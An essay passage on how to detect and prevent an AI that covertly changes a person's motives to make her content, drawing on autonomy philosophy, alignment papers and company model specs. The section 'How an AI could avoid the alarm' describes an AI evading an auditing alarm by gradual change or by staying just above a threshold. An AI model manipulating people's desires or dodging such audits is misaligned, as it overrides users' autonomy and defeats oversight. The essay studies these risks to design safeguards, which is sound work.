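If an inquiry is triggered whenever variety falls by more than half, both contentment and the exam trigger one. The share of active days helps to tell them apart, but only because the auditor has decided that resting doesn't count as activity. That decision would be unfair to someone taking a long break after years of overwork.

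Most alarms would be false if pacification were rare. Suppose an AI has pacified ten people out of 1,000, and another 50 show a similar fall because of exams, new babies, illness or grief. If the alarm goes off for nine of the ten and all of the 50, it is right about 15% of the time. An alarm should therefore start an inquiry and perhaps pause the intervention, but nobody should automatically change Ana's brain back.

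Large groups give much clearer evidence. Suppose the designers give the AI to 100,000 people chosen at random and withhold it from another 100,000. At the same rates, they would expect about 5,900 alarms in the first group and 5,000 in the second, a gap of 900, while chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 100. With 1,000 people in each group, the expected gap would be nine, which chance could easily produce. The designers can make this comparison only while many people still live without the AI.

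#### When is a fall innocent?

Robeyns quotes Rod Hick and Tania Burchardt, who distinguish three kinds of differences in outcomes. Some almost certainly reflect a lack of capability; hardly anyone chooses to be assaulted, for example. Others may partly reflect preferences, but policymakers can reasonably ignore this. For the third kind, policymakers need more evidence to tell whether the difference reflects preferences or a lack of capability. A sudden fall in how many options someone uses is of this third kind.

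Cohen's passive benefits explain many harmless drops in how much people use their options. If an AI got rid of malaria, people would stop buying mosquito nets and going to clinics, and nobody should want them to start again. Ana might make fewer trips because the AI had cured an illness that used to send her to hospital every week. The auditor should check whether she has lost something she valued or only a chore.

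A fall is also more likely to be innocent if it began before the AI intervened, or if Ana is pursuing something that explains it. After the exam, she should go back to seeing her friends. A new baby may change her life for much longer, but she can say what she is giving up and why, and other new parents change in similar ways. The fall may also be innocent if she understood and agreed to the change beforehand.

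The fall is more concerning if it began just after the intervention, affects many unrelated activities and has no explanation except that she no longer feels like doing them. The auditor should keep investigating even if she says she is happy. The auditor can't tell from these figures whether her change of desire was legitimate, and still has to decide that.

#### How an AI could avoid the alarm

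An AI could pacify Ana slowly. If the share of days on which she rests rose by three percentage points a month, her variety would never fall by half between one eight-week period and the next, but within two years she would be resting every day. The auditor could instead compare her with a fixed starting point, which would catch the slow change but also flag many people who had simply grown older or changed their interests.

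The alarm would also become less useful if the designers penalized the AI for setting it off, because the AI could then aim to keep people's variety just above the threshold. If Ana rested five days a week instead of two and a half, and divided the rest of her time in the same proportions as before, her variety would be 1.85, while the alarm goes off only below about 1.81. This is a good reason to keep the figures out of the AI's reward, but an AI with some other reason to pacify people might still work out how to avoid an inquiry.

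Manufactured motives might not set off the alarm. If the AI replaced Ana's wishes with new ones, and she went out as often as before to the same mixture of places, her figures would still be 64% and 3.6. The auditor would need a record of what the AI did to her to discover the change.

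## Protecting the way people's motives are formed

Ana's neighbour, who read a few books and decided to stay at home, ended up wanting the same few things as contented Ana. The two women differ in how their wants changed, which no count of their options would show, whether or not it includes the options they use. The third repair therefore forbids an AI to change what people want by bypassing their own ability to think about it. An auditor could check much of this from a record of the AI's actions, without deciding how many options Ana really has.

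### Endorsement and history

Philosophers have proposed two main kinds of test for whether a desire is a person's own. Harry Frankfurt's is based on the person as she is now. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) separates first-order desires, such as wanting to rest, from second-order desires, which are about first-order ones. Roughly, someone acts of her own free will when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. Like the rule that counts only the obstacles a person would disown, this test flags apathy that Ana minds but not her contentment.

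An AI that can change Ana's first-order desires can presumably change her second-order ones too, but it may not need to, since someone who feels wonderful has little reason to wish she felt otherwise. Frankfurt accepted this consequence, holding that if a manipulator gives someone a new character and she identifies with it, she is responsible for what she then does. He was writing about freedom and responsibility, so he could still agree that the AI wronged Ana on Monday night, but a designer can't derive a rule against the change from his test.

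Under John Christman's test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), a desire is a person's own only if she didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it. Her ability to examine herself must also be unimpaired, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Ana's wish to rest fails the test because she would have refused the procedure if someone had described it to her on Monday evening. The neighbour, by contrast, knew she was reading and thinking, and she didn't mind where it led.

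It matters which Ana does the imagined reflecting. In Christman's later version, from *The Politics of Persons* (2009), the test is whether a person would feel alienated from a desire if she now reflected on how she acquired it. Contented Ana might learn exactly how she acquired hers and not feel alienated. Christman also requires that nothing has distorted her reflection. That may rule her out, but somebody would have to show that the AI had distorted her judgment as well as her mood. The 1991 version is safer for an AI designer, who can then rely on the reflection of Monday's Ana, whom the AI hasn't yet changed.

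Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) describes a case that is almost Ana's in reverse. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her equally talented colleague Beth cares more about other things. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires brainwashers to instill Ann's values in Beth without Beth's knowledge. Beth then works as hard as Ann and fully approves of doing so. Frankfurt's test gives the same result for both women, but Mele thinks that only Ann governs her own life in this respect. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for assessing and revising her values, and left her with values she can't in practice get rid of. Mele makes an exception for people who arrange the bypassing themselves, such as a smoker who asks a hypnotist to remove his craving.

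Beth's new love of work is a manufactured motive. It would score well under a target that rewards people for using their options, but it fails Mele's test for the same reason that Ana's contentment does.

Tests based on history are hard to apply to a child whom an AI has kept contented from birth. She has no earlier preferences to consult, and nobody chooses their first values. The designer could say that the AI kept her capacities from developing rather than bypassing them, but would then need a standard for how a child ought to develop. Gradual persuasion is also hard to judge. Suppose that an AI shows Ana one true story a day about people who are happier for staying at home. She thinks about each story, so it isn't clear that the AI has bypassed her capacities, yet this is the route to bliss that Byrnes worried about.

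### Which version of Ana should the AI serve?

Researchers who train AI on human preferences face much the same choice between Monday's Ana and Tuesday's. The usual methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function, which scores how good each outcome is for her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a family of functions R_θ, where θ (theta) is the person's cognitive state, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world.

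Carroll and colleagues give the example of an AI that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would rate the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at 100. If the AI scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment, three exposures total 100, so it converts him. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time have roughly this objective, although nobody chose to maximize clicks for that reason.

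Ana's case works the same way, but more slowly. Suppose Monday's Ana would rate the brain change at −100, ordinary help is worth 7 a day to her, and once changed she would rate each day at 9.5. Over T days, help is worth 7T and the change is worth −100 + 9.5(T − 1). The change has the higher total from day 44 onwards. An AI that plans a year ahead would therefore make the change, because Ana's later ratings would outweigh her horror on the first day.

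Scoring every day by Monday's preferences penalizes the change, but it also holds Ana to the preferences she had when the AI met her. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of problem reward lock-in. In their example, a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's values while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns. An AI that first met Ana on Tuesday would learn that she values rest and work to keep her resting.

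Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count, and find faults in all of them. Some encourage the AI to influence people in bad ways, while others are so cautious that in many settings the AI may do nothing. One of the cautious ones rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable, which roughly means that every version of the person the AI could bring about must think the result at least as good as inaction. That rule forbids pacifying Ana, because Monday's Ana objects. It would also stop the AI from helping someone overcome an addiction if he preferred, while addicted, to be left alone.

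### Four other proposals applied to Ana

#### Comparing her prospects with the AI on and off

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed a condition called non-obstruction. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals if, for every goal P in the set,

V_P(AI on) ≥ V_P(AI off).

V_P is how well goal P would be met if the person had it and acted on it. Like goal-conditioned power, the condition covers many goals and doesn't require the AI to know which one a person has.

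Non-obstruction can rule out making Ana content, though, while goal-conditioned power may not reflect the change. Suppose that on the day the designers decide whether to switch on the AI, Ana wants to travel. If they leave it off, she goes to the coast several times a year, but if they switch it on, the AI changes her motives that night and she never goes again. She does worse by her original goal with the AI on, so the AI has obstructed her.

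This works only if the imagined Ana can lose her goal during the story. If the designers model her as someone who wakes up every morning wanting to travel, no matter what the AI did overnight, the change has no effect on V_P. The phrase "if she had this goal" describes both calculations, so a programmer could easily write the wrong one.

The comparison with an inactive AI also sets a low bar when people would do badly without help. If Ana were ill and could manage only one more trip by herself, an AI could cure her, take her to the coast twice, and then pacify her. She would still have travelled more than if the AI had done nothing.

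#### Not rewarding the change

The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues remove the AI's reason to make the change. The AI compares each possible action with a baseline action, but counts only the difference the action makes along causal paths the designers approved. Variables off those paths keep the values they would naturally have.

An AI could make Ana happier by improving her circumstances or by changing her motives. Suppose its designers count only the happiness gained the first way. If her happiness starts at 6 out of 10, company and better health would raise it to 7, a gain of 1. The brain change to her motives would raise it to 9.5, but that would count as a gain of 0 because her circumstances would not improve, so the AI would choose ordinary help. The designers would also have to exclude gains from stimulating her pleasure directly, since an electrode could do this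 without first changing her preferences.

However, the method doesn't forbid the change, so Ana could still become listless as a side effect. The result also depends on the baseline action. If the AI in the baseline already soothes Ana for hours every evening, the "natural" motives in the calculation are shaped by that soothing.

#### Scoring agency directly

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an AI can carry out people's intentions perfectly and still be unsafe, because it can change those intentions. They would add a separate term for agency to the AI's objective. Each goal available to a person gets a value f, which reflects how much the goal contributes to her long-term wellbeing and how able she is to achieve it. When an action lowers a goal's value, the AI multiplies the remaining value by a penalty factor ζ (unrelated to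 the exponent ζ in Heitzig and Potham's formula). The penalty is meant to prevent large gains on some goals from offsetting the complete loss of others.

The formula doesn't achieve this, because zero multiplied by any penalty factor is still zero. Suppose Ana's four goals are worth 5 each, for a total of 20, and ζ is 0.1. An action that lowers the value of travel from 5 to 4 leaves a total of 15 + 0.4 = 15.4. An action that destroys the goal leaves 15, which is only 0.4 lower. If the value of friendship rises to 10 at the same time, the score returns to 20. Subtracting a large multiple of whatever the person lost would work better.

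Even with that correction, f may not fall if the change leaves Ana content, because seeing friends still contributes to her long-term wellbeing and she is still able to do it. f should fall if she becomes severely apathetic, because apathy reduces her ability to achieve the goal. Mitelut and colleagues also suggest checking an AI's actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A right to liberty or to freedom of opinion might protect Ana better than the formula.

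#### Treating it as a failure of assistance

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, draw on Sen and Nussbaum to define when an AI truly assists someone. The AI must improve her ability to advance her life plans and wellbeing while upholding her fundamental rights. They contrast such assistance with unjustified paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination.

The AI's treatment of Ana looks like unjustified paternalism, since the AI changed her for her own happiness without giving her a say. It is also domination by Pettit's reasoning. The framework would therefore forbid it, at least if her rights include a say over her own mind. But an AI that asked about her life plans only on Tuesday would learn that she plans to rest, and might conclude that it was assisting her very well.

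### Slow changes that nobody intended

An AI could narrow what people want without doing anything as drastic as changing Ana's brain. Mitelut and colleagues simulated this with a person who repeatedly chooses among four actions. In their first simulation, the actions pay 1, 4, 10 and 100 points with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%, so each pays 1 point on average. After learning from 10,000 choices, an AI still ranked one action best 31% of the time and another only 18% of the time, because of luck in when the rewards arrived.

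In the later simulations by Mitelut and colleagues, the value the person placed on each action drifted at random. Without an AI, she kept choosing all four actions about equally often. The researchers then added an AI that recommended whatever it predicted she would value most and slightly raised the value of what it recommended. Each increase was only 1/200 the size of the random influences, but she ended up choosing a single action nearly all the time. This happened even though the AI was truthful and had exact information about what she valued.

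The result is less surprising given that random pushes mostly cancel out while steady ones add up. After 10,000 steps, random pushes of size 1 leave a value roughly 100 away from where it started, and a push of 0.005 that always goes the same way moves it by 50. The simulation shows what follows if an AI's influence is steady and self-reinforcing, but it doesn't show whether real people respond this way. They get bored and have friends who disagree with the AI, and either could weaken its influence.

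Mitelut and colleagues tried two remedies that are relevant to Ana. An AI that knew only the person's original values caused less narrowing but didn't prevent it, so consulting Monday's preferences isn't enough if the AI's advice still shifts them. When the researchers set a hard limit on how far the AI could change the value of any option, all four options were preserved. That limit would directly forbid what the AI did to Ana, because it applies to how much she values each option, whether or not the option remains open. The researchers call the result trivial, and it doesn't show how to measure such values in a real person.

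Some evidence suggests that the way people use chatbots is changing slowly. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examines how people ask AI to settle personal questions, such as whether to quit a job or stay in a relationship. In 68,000 prompts from public datasets, this use rose between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users. Another 140,000 prompts, which 52 volunteers donated from their own histories, showed similar trends. Many of the volunteers hadn't realized how often they asked AI such questions and were dissatisfied when they saw the analysis.

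This is close to a practical version of Christman's test of whether people would have resisted a process if they had paid attention to it. The volunteers objected only once they had seen the record, so asking people whether they are happy with an AI can be misleading. Still, 52 people who agree to donate their chat histories may not be typical, and handing over decisions isn't the same as losing the desire to do things. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), which presents Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million conversations, likewise finds that the potential for disempowerment appears to be increasing.

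### What separates treatment from pacification?

The main objection to protecting people's motives is that all help changes them. A good teacher makes students want to learn, and a friend's company can make someone want to go out again. Treatment for depression changes motives on purpose, and antidepressants do so without going through the person's reasoning. A rule against "bypassing" reasoning would therefore forbid antidepressants, unless it covered only changes away from some normal baseline, which someone would have to define.

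Mathematics alone won't settle this. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story behind one of their examples, while keeping all the numbers, can make bad influence look desirable. Bob's numbers could equally describe a depressed man who dreads therapy and is later glad he had it. The proposals also differ in how they would handle someone like Laura, the depressed librarian, if she asked an AI for treatment:

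| Rule for the AI | Making Ana contented | Treating Laura's depression |
|---|---|---|
| Score each day by the person's preferences that day | Rewards it | Rewards it |
| Score every day by her original preferences | Penalizes it | Rewards it, because she wants to recover |
| Influence her only if every version of her agrees | Forbids it | Allows it only if no version of her would object |
| Non-obstruction | Forbids it, if she can lose her goal in the model | Allows it, because she could have refused |
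| Path-specific objective | Doesn't reward it | Doesn't reward it |
| Limit on how far the AI may shift what she values | Forbids it | Forbids it, if the limit covers increases |

The path-specific objective and the limit on shifts protect Ana by keeping the AI from influencing motives in general, so they also keep it from helping Laura. A designer who wants an AI to help both women needs a way to distinguish their cases.

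#### Consent

Laura asked for the change, but Ana didn't. Consent also allows treatment to satisfy non-obstruction, because if the AI asks first, a woman who wants to recover will say yes and one who wants to be left alone will say no. Treatment with consent fits Mele's exception for people who arrange a change in themselves.

The consent has to come before the change, because Ana would gladly approve of it once she was contented. It also has to come from someone whose motives the AI hasn't already shaped, because an AI trying to pacify Ana could spend a year persuading her to ask for the change.

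Some people can't give meaningful consent. Patients with auto-activation deficit often do what others ask of them, so a patient who agrees to take a drug may only be complying, and might agree just as readily to one that made him worse. A person in a severe manic episode may refuse treatment but, if treated anyway, be grateful a month later. In such cases, doctors usually rely on what the patient wanted earlier and what would be good for him, and an AI would need similar rules.

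Consent beforehand doesn't guarantee approval afterwards either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI could give him the motivation he lacks, but he would hate living as a poet. If he understands this and still asks, it seems reasonable for the AI to help him, as a friend might, and also to let him stop.

#### Reversibility

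A rule might allow an AI to change people's motives only in ways they can undo. The change that made Ana content could meet this condition. The AI could put a button beside her bed that restored her old motives, and she would never press it. She would be protected only if somebody else could press it, or if the change wore off by itself.

Under the second, more promising arrangement, the change lapses after 90 days and the AI may renew it only if Ana asks while she is her old self. She can then remember both lives and choose between them. KD had a similar opportunity when he spent four weeks off his first drug. But a regular lapse would be cruel to someone whose depression returned each time, and memories of intense pleasure could make Ana want to go back for much the same reason that people return to heroin.

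Treating people well doesn't require every change to be reversible. People can't easily regain a fear of flying they lost through therapy, or unlearn how to read. Reversibility mainly limits the damage if an AI has misjudged what a person wants.

#### Responsiveness to reasons

A person usually responds to more reasons after treatment and to fewer after pacification. For example, dopamine drugs made KD responsive to money again. Contented Ana is unmoved on Tuesday by an invitation, an interesting book or a sunny day, each of which would have moved her on Monday.

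To apply this test, an auditor would present the same reasons to a person before and after a change. Measuring how much the person does would be a poor substitute, because successful treatment for mania makes people do less but lets them respond again to concerns such as their savings or need for sleep. Similarly, a gambler who recovers stops responding to the odds on a horse and starts considering whether he can pay his rent.

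The auditor still has to decide which reasons matter. This is easier in medicine, where patients and doctors mostly agree on what counts as recovery, than in a dispute over whether a quiet life at home is worth living.

The three tests give different results for different changes:

| Change | Did the person ask for it? | Is it easy to undo? | Do more good reasons move her afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
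| A dopamine drug for apathy | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Therapy that cures a phobia | Yes | No | Yes |
| Emergency treatment for mania | Often not | Usually | Yes |
| Contentment that Ana never asked for | No | Yes, but she won't | No |
| An implanted timetable that she enjoys | No | Yes, but she won't | Perhaps |
| Lasting bliss that she chose in advance | Yes | Perhaps | No |

Consent seems the best main rule for people who can give it, because it lets them judge the reasons for themselves. For people who can't, such as a patient in a manic episode, the better guide is whether a change restores their responsiveness to reasons. Neither rule handles every case alone. Responsiveness might allow the AI to implant a flexible love of study that Ana never asked for, and consent allows it to give bliss to anyone who chooses it. People disagree about whether an AI should provide that bliss because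 they disagree about how far people may give up their own future choices.

### Could an AI raise people's mood and leave their motives alone?

In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the philosopher David Pearce proposes using biotechnology to replace all suffering with "gradients of bliss", which might make pacification unnecessary. People would still feel better when things went well and worse when they went badly, but even their low points would be very pleasant. Pearce rejects uniform bliss, partly because feelings that never varied would not help people decide what to do.

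With invented numbers, suppose that Ana enjoys an evening with friends at 7 out of 10 and an evening of rest at 5. In the standard formula that Heitzig and Potham use, with β = 1, she goes out e² / (e² + 1) = 88% of the time. An AI could raise her mood in several ways:

| What the AI does | Friends | Rest | How often she goes out | Her average happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 5 | 88% | 6.8 |
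| Raises both equally | 9.5 | 7.5 | 88% | 9.3 |
| Raises both and narrows the gap | 9.9 | 9.7 | 55% | 9.8 |
| Raises both to the maximum | 10 | 10 | 50% | 10 |

Pearce envisions making both evenings happier by the same amount, which would leave Ana's choices exactly as they were. But an AI that maximizes happiness would prefer to close the gap between them, because the less happy evening has more room to improve. Pearce expects that future people could feel pleasures far beyond today's range, but the AI would still have this incentive if happiness had a maximum. The designers would therefore have to require the AI to preserve the gaps.

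The formula treats pleasure and drive as the same thing, but Berridge's experiments on wanting and liking show that they are different. Ana could enjoy seeing her friends much more than resting and still not go to see them. So an AI following Pearce's proposal would have to check her drive separately.

A rare medical case suggests that people can have a high mood and still lead active lives. In 2019, researchers described a Scottish woman with a genetic mutation who felt almost no pain or anxiety and never seemed depressed. She had worked as a teacher and raised children. But she had also burned herself and noticed only when she smelled it, which shows that people can be harmed when a feeling no longer responds to what happens to them.

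Pearce's version would leave Ana far better off than contentment would, since she would still travel, study and see her friends. But if an AI did it to her secretly, it would still have left her out of the decision. Ana might well have said yes on Monday, and the AI would lose very little by asking.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The two companies' public rules for their models include parts of this third repair. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) lists human agency among five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

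Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model undermines human agency when it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants." A model should consider how a user might respond to new information or more time to think, and may help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have already made. An AI following this rule couldn't justify changing Ana's brain by predicting that she would have agreed if she had known how good it would feel.

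The rules are weaker on side effects. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI moved the principle about controlling and communicating side effects from the highest level of authority, which nobody can override, to one that users can override. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

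Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to influence people in ways that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency, which is very close to Mele's condition. It adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Its standard for reliance on Claude is closer to Frankfurt's, and accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Contented Ana might endorse hers, so the rule against bypassing rational agency is what mainly protects her.

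HumanAgencyBench, a 2025 test by Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues, shows that supporting people's agency in general doesn't guarantee leaving their values alone. It scored chatbots on six ways of supporting a user's agency, such as encouraging learning and not manipulating the user's values. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation.

A test of single conversations also can't detect a change that builds up over months. To notice it, users would need to see their own history, as Cheng's volunteers did. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a way for people to reflect on how they use Claude, but this can help only those who still want to reflect.
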